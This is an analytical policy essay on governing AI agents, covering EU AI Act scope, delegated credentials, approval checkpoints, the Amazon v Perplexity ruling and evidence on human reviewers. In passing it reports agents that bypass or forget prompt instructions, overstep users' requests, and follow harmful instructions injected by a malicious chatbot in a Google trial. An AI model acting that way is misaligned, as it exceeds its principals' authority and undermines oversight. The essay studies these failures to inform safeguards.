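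The draft guidelines largely close the most obvious loophole, which is for a provider to describe its agent as an all-purpose assistant and never mention hiring. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes the same uses. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this approach as "much-needed clarity".

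The European Commission also sees no need for a separate legal category, because the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover agents, though it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Article 25 also supports using the existing law, because it moves the provider's duties to whoever changes an AI system's purpose. A legislature that wrote special rules for agents would have to define them, and the Commission notes that people use the term for several different things.

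This reply works well for fixed uses but less well for fixed roles. A careful vendor will respond to the guidelines by excluding high-risk uses in every document, and B will then have to spot forbidden uses despite knowing less about the system. The reply also depends on somebody deciding to change the purpose. When C types a one-line request for a designer, no document changes. It is unclear whether such a request changes the agent's purpose, which would make B answerable under Article 25, or is only a misuse, which by definition lies outside the intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on that article.

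AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* advises teams to review the classification whenever they change an agent's purpose, data access, tools or affected users. That should catch B's decision to screen applicants, but it would probably miss C's request. Limiting access is more dependable, because an agent that cannot open the applications folder cannot rank the people in it. Hacker and Holweg's *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* argues for a larger change, shifting oversight to the "orchestration layer", where agents interact with one another and with outside systems. A check there could in principle catch a regulated task when it arises, regardless of what the provider wrote months earlier.

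South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, attaches duties to a list of "high-impact" uses that includes hiring, much as the EU AI Act does, but it has no equivalent of the bans in Article 5 of the EU act. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that another Korean statute, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. Because a shutdown applies to a service that is already running, it can work even if nobody predicted how people would use the service. But it is a much blunter remedy than a condition on one use, because shutting down B's agent for ranking job applicants would also stop the chair orders.

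## When must an AI agent ask a person first?

No AI-specific law requires firm B's agent to ask anyone before it orders chairs from seller D. B chooses when the agent must wait for approval, and the published guidance on this choice is voluntary. But approval from employee C is worth little if B cannot tell later who placed an order, or if the agent's login gives it far more access than C intended. B must therefore first decide how C delegates authority to the agent.

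### How authority passes from a person to an agent

The quickest way to set up the agent is to give it C's password. D's shop then cannot tell the agent from C, and B's records do not show which of them approved the €9,000 order. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards institute, says this is already common and warns that it undermines accountability, above all in payments, where nobody should be able to deny a transaction later.

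The alternative is to give the agent its own credentials, the digital proof that a program presents to get into an account, and to link them to whoever runs it. For the chairs, the whole delegation might look like this:

| Part | What B sets | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent has its own ID, registered to C's department | Doubt about whether C or the agent acted |
| Scope | It may order furniture from three approved suppliers | Use of the same login to open customer files |
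| Time | The credentials expire at the end of the month | A thief using a leaked key next year |
| Spending limits | €2,000 per order without approval, €10,000 in total | One large mistake, or a large order split into small ones |
| Signed instruction | C's request and its limits carry a digital signature | A dispute about what C asked for |
| Revocation | B can cancel the credentials at any moment | Further orders after something looks wrong |
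| Passing authority on | A freight agent may see the delivery address but may not pay | A helper with more power than its task needs |

Much of the technology for this already exists. OAuth 2.0, an established standard for giving a program access to part of an account, supports credentials that expire quickly and work only for a narrow purpose. Another protocol makes a stolen credential useless without a second secret. But many agents still use long-lived keys that work for anyone who holds them, and people often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

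Passing authority from one agent to another is harder. If the purchasing agent delegates to a freight agent, which delegates to a customs agent, each should receive no more authority than the one before it. NIST points to specifications still under development that would carry the terms of the original permission down such a chain. Revocation has to reach every agent in the chain, because cancelling the first agent's credentials does little if the other agents hold their own. Revocation also comes too late for an order that D has already accepted.

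### A signed mandate for payments

Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, combines most of these parts in a working payment system, where an AI agent runs the company's monthly payroll. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the system's rules.

Before each payroll run, the human resources director issues the agent a signed credential valid only for that month. It lists the employee records the agent may use, the rates for compulsory contributions, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the bank transfer, set at total base salaries plus a margin. A secure area of the hardware checks every step against these terms and blocks anything outside them. The agent sees only reference codes, never salaries or account numbers, so nobody can trick it into revealing them. A tamper-proof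 log records every step, including blocked ones.

The director approves the boundaries once a month instead of approving each payment. This saves a lot of clicking, but an overpayment smaller than the margin could still go through. B could use the same design for office supplies, with a signed monthly budget and a list of suppliers in place of the payroll terms.

When an agent buys from another company, the seller's system must also be able to process the mandate. IMDA recommends standardised protocols for agents that handle financial transactions and refers to protocols from OpenAI, Google and Alipay. These are the companies' own specifications, and no law requires D to accept them.

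### Where Singapore puts the checkpoints

Singapore launched its framework on 22 January 2026 as guidance for organisations that deploy agents, according to a press release from its digital development ministry (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The May version, revised again in June, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies, and the framework remains voluntary.

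IMDA distinguishes between what an agent can access and how freely it can decide. To limit access, an organisation should give each agent only the tools and data its task requires, for a limited time, and normally without letting the agent pass them on. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent permissions they lack themselves. For example, a person who may spend up to €5,000 should not be able to authorise an agent to spend more. To limit how freely the agent decides, the organisation can make it follow a fixed procedure.

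For both access and approvals, IMDA prefers limits in the surrounding software to instructions in the agent's prompt. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA advises firms to enforce approvals through the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" instructions in its prompt.

The framework is less convincing on identity. It would let a firm tie an agent's identity to a person, a department or "a supervising agent". An AI agent cannot be held responsible for anything, so the last option works only if the chain of supervision ends with a person or an organisation.

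IMDA suggests four kinds of approval checkpoint:

- **High stakes:** editing sensitive data, final decisions in fields such as healthcare, or steps that may create liability.
- **Irreversible acts:** deleting data permanently, sending communications or making payments.
- **Unusual behaviour:** for example, choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- **The user's own limits:** for example, purchases above a certain amount.

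Read literally, the second kind covers every order B's agent places and every email in which it asks D for a price. But elsewhere IMDA describes an arrangement in which the agent asks only about payments above a set amount. IMDA also accepts that continuous oversight of all agents' work becomes impractical at scale. The list therefore seems to give examples to weigh rather than a minimum.

Dayos, a business software company, scored each type of request to its IT help desk on how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent resolves the issue with the employee who asked, and a reviewer samples its work every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A debate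 about approvals can easily overlook the option of keeping the agent off a task altogether.

Dayos classes the first group as "fully reversible", which is doubtful for password resets. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset will not recover whatever the impostor copied in between. A firm should ask whether it can undo an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

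It also matters how long an approval lasts. In Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, permission to edit files ends with the session, but permission to run a particular command can last for the whole project. If a later command resembles an approved one but contains something suspicious, the assistant can ask again. B needs a similar rule for payments. C's approval of D as a supplier should not extend to a later message announcing that D has a new bank account.

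The request should be short and make the risk clear. "Forty chairs from D, €9,000, no returns after 14 days, 30% more expensive than last year" is more useful to C than ten pages of logs. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that the approver also give written reasons. If nobody answers, the agent should treat that as a refusal. These measures are sensible, but the companies' accounts of their approval systems don't compare errors with and without the checkpoints.

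### What NIST has produced so far

American guidance is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, on 5 February. They asked for comments by 2 April on a possible NIST project that would demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference notice *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

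NIST has since released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously. The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the page's term for AI), still presents the project's scope and value as open questions and a draft project description as a later step. B can borrow ideas from this work, but NIST has no finished guide to agent identity, binding or voluntary, for B to follow.

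NIST warns that an agent that asks for approval too often trains its user to click "allow" just to end the requests, which it calls consent fatigue. Attackers sometimes exploit the same weakness by sending a person login requests until they give in and accept one. A possible remedy is for the user to approve a plan for the whole task in advance, as an air traffic controller clears a flight plan. Each request then matters more, but B must still decide which plans and orders are worth a person's time.

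### A test for when to ask

A simple calculation gives a first answer. It needs four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the proposed action is bad;
- *L*, the loss if a bad action goes ahead;
- *d*, the share of bad actions that the reviewer catches;
- *c*, the cost of asking.

If the agent does not ask, the average loss per action is *p* × *L*. If it asks, B pays *c* every time and still loses *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*) on average, because the reviewer misses some bad actions. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

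> *p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Suppose one order in 200 is bad, C catches 80% of the bad ones, and asking costs €0.50, about a minute of C's time at €30 an hour. The agent should then ask whenever the possible loss exceeds 0.50 ÷ (0.005 × 0.8), which is €125. The threshold moves a great deal with the inputs:

| Situation | *p* | *d* | *c* | Ask if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary order, attentive reviewer | 0.5% | 0.8 | €0.50 | €125 |
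| Ordinary order, reviewer who mostly clicks "yes" | 0.5% | 0.1 | €0.50 | €1,000 |
| Unusual order | 5% | 0.8 | €0.50 | €12.50 |
| Ordinary order, reviewer must phone the supplier | 0.5% | 0.8 | €10 | €2,500 |

The unusual order supports IMDA's advice to ask about outliers even when the sums are small. B should worry more about the inattentive reviewer. The next section covers how often real reviewers catch errors, but their attention plainly depends on how much B asks of them, so extra checkpoints for small orders can make those for large orders less effective. Suppose an order carries a possible loss of €500. If C is attentive, checking it saves B €2 on average, four times what the check costs. If B then adds dozens of requests about printer paper and C's catch rate drops to 10%, the same check saves only €0.25, less than it costs.

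*L* is the loss from a mistaken order, not the order's price. If D will take back €9,000 of chairs for a €100 fee, a mistaken order costs B about €100, and the agent need not ask. A €400 sign with the wrong company name is worthless, so the agent should ask before ordering one. B's limit of €2,000 per order depends only on price. With an attentive reviewer and one bad order in 200, that limit is right only if a bad order typically costs about 6% of its price to put right. If B would lose the full price, the limit is right only if about one order in 3,200 is bad.

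B will not know *p* at the start. It could have C check every order for a few months and count the bad ones, but at a rate of 0.5%, 1,000 orders would include only about five, so the estimate would be rough. The rate can also change suddenly, and a rate measured with honest sellers is a poor guide to how the agent will handle a dishonest one. IMDA reports a trial with Google in which testers used a malicious chatbot to give a browsing agent harmful instructions, and the agent sometimes went to web addresses that the chatbot supplied.

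### What the calculation leaves out

The formula uses averages, which are a poor guide when B could not recover from the loss. Suppose a particular transfer has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly sending away all €500,000 of B's cash. Asking would save €0.40 on average and cost €0.50, so under the formula the agent would not ask, even though a single error would close the firm. Other irreversible harms, such as sending a colleague's home address to the wrong people, have no obvious price.

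The formula's result also depends on whose losses B counts. If the agent wrongly drops the local furniture maker from its shortlist, B may pay €50 too much for its chairs while the furniture maker loses a €3,000 sale. A €50 loss gives B no reason to ask, but B would have a reason if it counted the furniture maker's loss or if the law made B pay for it.

If an agent applies the test to each small action separately, it may never ask, even when checking the actions together would be worthwhile. Suppose it places forty orders with a possible loss of €100 each. Checking one saves €0.40 and costs €0.50, so the agent never asks, even though the possible losses total €4,000. Checking all forty separately would cost €20 and save only €16. But if C can review the whole batch at once and still catch 80% of the bad orders, the check also saves €16 and is worthwhile even if it takes ten minutes and costs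 €5.

B should therefore start with fixed rules. The agent must always ask before an act that could ruin the firm, cause serious irreversible harm or seriously hurt an outsider, regardless of the averages. B should also keep a running total of the agent's spending, so that the agent asks when many small orders add up. B can then use the formula for ordinary cases, re-estimating *p* whenever it changes the model or connects a new tool.

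### Whose permission does the agent need?

C's approval lets the agent spend B's money, but D may not want the agent in its shop. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court over this issue since November 2025.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an Assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's account. Amazon told Perplexity before the release that it would not authorise this. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian statute.

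An earlier case supported Amazon's position. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could shut out the company Power Ventures even though Facebook's users had willingly shared their logins with it, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. In March 2026 a district judge found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. She ordered Perplexity to keep out of those accounts while the case continued.

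On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set her order aside. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) takes the reasoning step by step:

1. The statute applies to someone who "accesses" a computer, which means gaining entry to it.
2. Only the browser on the user's own machine contacts Amazon. The Assistant sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions.
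3. Perplexity's servers therefore never enter Amazon's.
4. The Assistant cannot be the one that gains access, because the statute has a person in mind and the Assistant is a tool.
5. The person who accesses Amazon is the user.

The judges added that the statute is also a criminal law, so courts should resolve doubts against liability. Amazon's reading might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for using the Assistant.

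The ruling does not give agents a right to enter. The court left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service for users, in a footnote that law professor Eric Goldman quotes in his comments after McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). It also left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. Amazon's conditions on agents apply to the customers who use the agents, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. If D has similar terms, an order could put B in breach of contract even though C properly approved it.

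The decision depends heavily on where the software runs. If Perplexity had operated the browser on its own servers, the same clicks might have counted as Perplexity's own access. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises agent companies to avoid direct connections between their systems and other people's websites. It makes little difference to a shop owner, though, whether an unwanted visitor's software runs on a laptop or in a data centre. Goldman sees good arguments on both sides. Amazon made its wishes clear, and it is fair to ask why the law should not back them. But if websites could easily create legal barriers through their terms, people might incur serious liability just by browsing without checking those terms.

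Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected the request on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place. The main case continues in the lower court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that by 21 September Amazon had returned to court, alleging that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something it had told the appeal judges. If the contradiction concerns the finding that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, the main ground for the ruling would be in doubt.

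Amazon has also blocked Meta's Muse from its store. A seller can most easily block an agent that identifies itself, so a company that follows the advice on identity risks losing access that a less candid rival keeps. B can avoid this problem by asking D for permission when it first opens an account, and by limiting the suppliers listed in the agent's credentials to those that have agreed.

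## Do human overseers catch an AI system's errors?

An approval checkpoint protects firm B only if employee C notices the bad orders. The calculation in the previous section assumed that C catches 80% of them when attentive. Reviewers caught 14% of the actions they should have refused in one 2026 experiment and 60% in another.

### What EU law expects of an overseer

The EU AI Act will make human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

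- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all;
- intervene in the system or stop it safely.

These duties would cover B's agent when it ranks job applicants, but not when it orders chairs.

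The Act's duty on automation bias is weak. A provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, and a warning in the manual might be enough, but knowing about a bias does not stop people from having it. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

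The deployer has lighter duties under *Article 26* (European Commission text). B must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per decision, and it does not require B to test whether its overseers catch errors.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that deployers need not put into practice the oversight measures that providers design. That seems too strong, because Article 26 requires B to follow the provider's instructions and mentions B "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". But B's duty then depends on how demanding those instructions are. If they call for a trained person to review each ranking, B could give one trained person 400 rankings to review in a morning, unless an authority decides that "necessary support" includes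 enough time. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the Act concentrates on providers and does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. Deployers have most of the control over an overseer's working conditions.

### How overseers performed in experiments

The European Commission's research service ran one of the largest tests, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The study recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and their pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed in a real task.

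A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned the "generic" group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Those who worked alone tended to favour women, those advised by the fair AI favoured neither men nor women, and those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women. But even when the AI clearly recommended one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the pattern algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

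Doctors have shown a more direct kind of deference. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Physicians whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free advice, so the course did not fully protect them. The trial doesn't show how the physicians would have done without ChatGPT's advice, because it only compares the effects of bad and good advice.

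Experience helps overseers catch an AI system's errors, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

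Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests, compared with 93% in the company's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably safe. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work, which shows they are willing to say no.

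In a test by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers did a coding exercise in which one permission request, partway through each session, showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Two such reviewers working independently would catch about a quarter of the dangerous commands between them.

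An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 that it missed, so using both would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most human approvals with the automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also doing an exercise, so they had less to lose than programmers whose own files are at risk. Even so, a catch rate of 14% is so low that only a very large correction would make these reviewers dependable. In an earlier test, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

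The experiment closest to C's job is in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people whose approval was needed for every action let through 96 of 238 unrequested ones, or 40%. Eleven of them approved an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass.

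Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. When that action is excluded, the share let through falls to 32%.

### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

In 2022 the American scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued from the evidence then available that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require.

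Green objected not only that overseers miss errors but also that an oversight duty can make a flawed system look acceptable. A welfare agency would struggle to defend software that stops people's benefits on its own, but it can defend the same software if an official signs each decision. The duty then gives the public a false sense of security and lets the agency and its supplier blame the official when a decision turns out to be wrong. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then be able to review and approve that case before the agency goes ahead.

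The hiring experiment gives his argument some support. A bank could buy the generic system, tell its staff that the system may discriminate, and truthfully announce that a human makes every decision, yet the women it turned down would be no better off.

The usual reply is that whether review helps depends on how well it is designed. The best evidence for this comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to two groups. Both groups assessed six cases with optional ChatGPT advice, which contained serious errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on three other language models' ratings of the advice. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence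 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The gain is real but could be small, and it depends on other models detecting ChatGPT's errors. Half the cases contained an error, far more than most overseers would see at work.

Other evidence also suggests that people catch some errors. Yan's participants stopped 60% of the unrequested actions, all of which would have gone ahead without them. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine cites British child welfare workers who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. In its writers' own experiment, however, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help looked no different from other doctors' notes. This is good evidence that the doctors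 did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a mistake.

Green could accept all of these results, because he asks for evidence about each form of oversight and does not claim that every form must fail. The disagreement is over whether the law should require oversight before anyone has shown that it works in that setting, and Green seems right that it should not. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". It does not mention a trial with real overseers and known errors, though a regulator could read it as calling for one. The Parliament Magazine piece argues that the AI Act should make such tests compulsory.

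### Why reviewers miss errors, and which remedies fit

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test fits NIST's warning that too many requests can cause consent fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that a system that asks for approval on everything can be less safe than one that asks selectively.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent failures and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. According to The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let everything through in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent at about 9% of steps, compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that they have moved from approving steps to watching the work. That is reasonable as long as they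 can undo the damage when they step in.

Yan's results are mixed on whether having fewer checkpoints helps. In one group, a model screened the actions and showed participants only ten of the 18. These participants blocked 54% of the unrequested actions, not far below the 60% for people who saw every request. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the screened group might do better than the other over a longer day.

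Another group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, each set to "allow", "ask" or "never". They saw 11 requests on average, but their rate of blocking unrequested actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed each action individually. They had set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", and approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them. Yan did not assign everyone in this group at random, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result suggests that people who reduce the number of requests do not automatically check the remaining ones more carefully.

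**Reviewers may have too little time.** Yan's participants who approved every action spent 142 seconds on 18 decisions, about eight seconds each. A trial description on MedPath lists time pressure and fatigue among the causes of automation bias in medicine. This is plausible, but none of the experiments above varied how long reviewers had. Protected time would give reviewers no other task and no target for the number of approvals, but its benefit is still an assumption.

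A reviewer who sees only the agent's proposal, with no independent information, can judge only whether it sounds right. In 31 of the 290 failure reports, the request showed a command without its effect on the user's files. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a medical review, reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check, and that the AI's explanations don't reliably help and can increase trust in wrong advice.

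Extra information is not always enough, though. The radiologists had the mammogram in front of them and still followed the wrong suggestion. This is a reason to have people record their own judgment before they see the machine's, so they can compare the two. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021 as one of several designs that force people to think before accepting advice. Taken together, the designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people liked them less. Staff who can choose how they review may therefore avoid them.

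People who have seen a hundred good proposals expect the next one to be good too. A more accurate system can therefore be harder to supervise, because its errors are rare and reviewers who trust its record may accept them. Planting test errors helps by making errors more common and showing which reviewers catch them. Airport security services do something similar with software that inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags.

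Planting errors also gives reviewers feedback, which the professionals in the hiring experiment said they lacked. Anthropic's test shows that this method can measure how often reviewers catch errors, but it does not show that reviewers improve when they know some requests are fake.

**Disagreeing can have personal consequences for the overseer.** Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Morgan and colleagues note that seniority in hospitals can stop junior staff from sharing opinions and even relevant facts. At firm B, C also has a reason not to disagree. If C rejects an order, a colleague will want to know why the chairs are late, but nobody asks C to justify an approval. Fewer checkpoints, protected time and planted errors would not change this. B would have to change what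 it rewards, for instance by not counting justified delays against C.

### Employee C and 200 purchases a day

Suppose the agent sends C 200 orders a day and, as in the earlier example, one in 200 is bad. Over 100 working days, C receives 20,000 orders, about 100 of them bad. Suppose also that ten orders a day are unusual in price, supplier or quantity, and that 5% of those are bad. The unusual orders then include about 50 bad ones, half of the total.

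| What C reviews | Assumed catch rate | C's time per day | Bad orders caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200, a minute each | 80% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 80 |
| All 200, eight seconds each | 14% | 27 minutes | 14 |
| All 200, eight seconds each, tired | 5% | 27 minutes | 5 |
| The ten unusual orders, two minutes each | 80% | 20 minutes | 40 |

The table is only an illustration, because the two low catch rates come from Anthropic's testers and the eight seconds from Yan's participants. The first row is the least realistic, because it assumes that C stays alert through more than three hours of almost identical requests. A firm that asks for the kind of review in the first row will probably get the kind in the second or third. C would then catch nearly three times as many bad orders, in less time, by reviewing only the ten unusual ones.

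The smaller workload also means that C never sees 50 bad orders. B needs other protection against these, such as a fixed list of suppliers, goods that seller D will take back and an automated check on every order. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, also recommends making mistakes reversible.

With ten orders, C has time to form a judgment before opening each of the agent's proposals, which C could not do 200 times a day. For an order of office chairs, C would first note that the office needs forty returnable chairs at about €170 each. A proposal for €9,000, or €225 a chair, with no returns would then stand out at once.

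B can test the arrangement by adding one fake bad order a day, which the system must be unable to place even if C approves it. If C catches 80 of the first 100, C's true catch rate is probably between 72% and 88%. B should tell C about the tests in advance and use them to judge the process, not to punish C. B should also count the good orders C rejects, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every fake. If C still catches few fakes when given ten orders and twenty quiet minutes, B should stop treating C's approval as a safeguard and reduce what the agent is allowed to buy.

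## How is compliance checked?

If employee C misses most of the fake orders, firm B needs other evidence that its purchasing agent keeps to its limits. Outsiders such as seller D, a rejected job applicant or a regulator also need evidence. They cannot watch the agent at work, so they depend on documents, certificates, logs and audits, most of which B or its suppliers produce.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. The first is to confirm that the activity a party declares complies with the rules, and the second is to confirm that there is no undeclared activity. The paper concerns states and data centres with thousands of AI chips, but the division also fits a small firm. An auditor can find that every logged order complies and still miss an order that the agent failed to log. The paper also warns that following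 a technical rule may not achieve the rule's purpose. For example, B's agent could keep every order below €2,000 and still waste the firm's money.

Most of the EU AI Act's checks concern high-risk systems, so several examples below use the agent's other task, ranking B's job applicants.

| Check | What the AI Act provides | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, conformity assessment, logs | Duties on providers of high-risk systems; deployers must keep logs too | Not in force until December 2027 or August 2028 |
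| Technical standards | Voluntary, but following one creates a presumption of compliance | One available since October 2026 |
| Regulators' access | Documents, data and, in some cases, source code and premises | Powers in force, but most duties on high-risk systems are not |
| Evaluation of general-purpose models | The European Commission may test a model itself | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Incident reports | Duties on providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models | For high-risk systems, from December 2027 in practice; for those models, since August 2025 |

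### Documents and self-assessment

Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it for ten years. The documentation covers the system's purpose, design, training data, oversight measures and test results. Small and medium-sized firms may simplify it, and the 2026 amendment extended this option to slightly larger companies.

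The file shows what B claimed and when. If B wrote that it had tested the agent for bias against women but cannot produce any results, an authority can pursue a clear breach. But the file cannot show how the agent will treat the next applicant. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) draws a contrast with construction, where software checks a building's design against the regulations once, before work begins. Agents make decisions every day, so somebody has to keep checking them.

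B then assesses itself under the internal control procedure in the European Union's *Annex VI*. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that the documentation shows a compliant product, and that the design process and the plan for monitoring the product after release match the documentation. B then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. No outsider has to review any of this beforehand. This procedure applies to seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment.

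The signature has some value because B takes legal responsibility for it. But the person who decides whether the bias test was good enough works for the firm that wants to use the system. The usual defence of self-assessment is that Europe has too few qualified assessors to examine every hiring tool. The European Union (2024) allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the other seven areas after considering how well self-assessment works and whether the assessors have the capacity. The Commission will have little evidence on how well self-assessment works until authorities have inspected a fair number of self-assessed systems.

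### Outside certification and the missing standards

The outside assessors are "notified bodies", organisations that a national authority has designated for the task. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, need one unless they have fully applied the relevant standards. Makers of regulated products, such as medical devices, need one where the law on that product requires it. A notified body reviews the provider's management system and documentation, and it can demand more tests or run its own. If it still can't tell whether the system complies, it can ask to examine the trained model.

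The body's assessment is better evidence than the provider's word, but it covers only the version assessed. A certificate lasts up to four years for a system listed in Annex III and up to five for a regulated product. A substantial change requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned and documented the change at the start. If a developer replaces an agent's underlying model every few months, the question of whether this exception applies will come up often.

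Assessors also need criteria, which a harmonised standard supplies by turning a legal phrase such as "quality management system" into requirements they can check one by one. The first for the AI Act is EN 18286, which covers how a provider governs, documents and controls its work on AI systems. A provider who follows it can presume compliance with the Act's article on quality management, but B could run an exemplary management system and still produce a biased ranking. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by the two European bodies that wrote the standard, therefore overstates its effect in claiming that it "changes everything".

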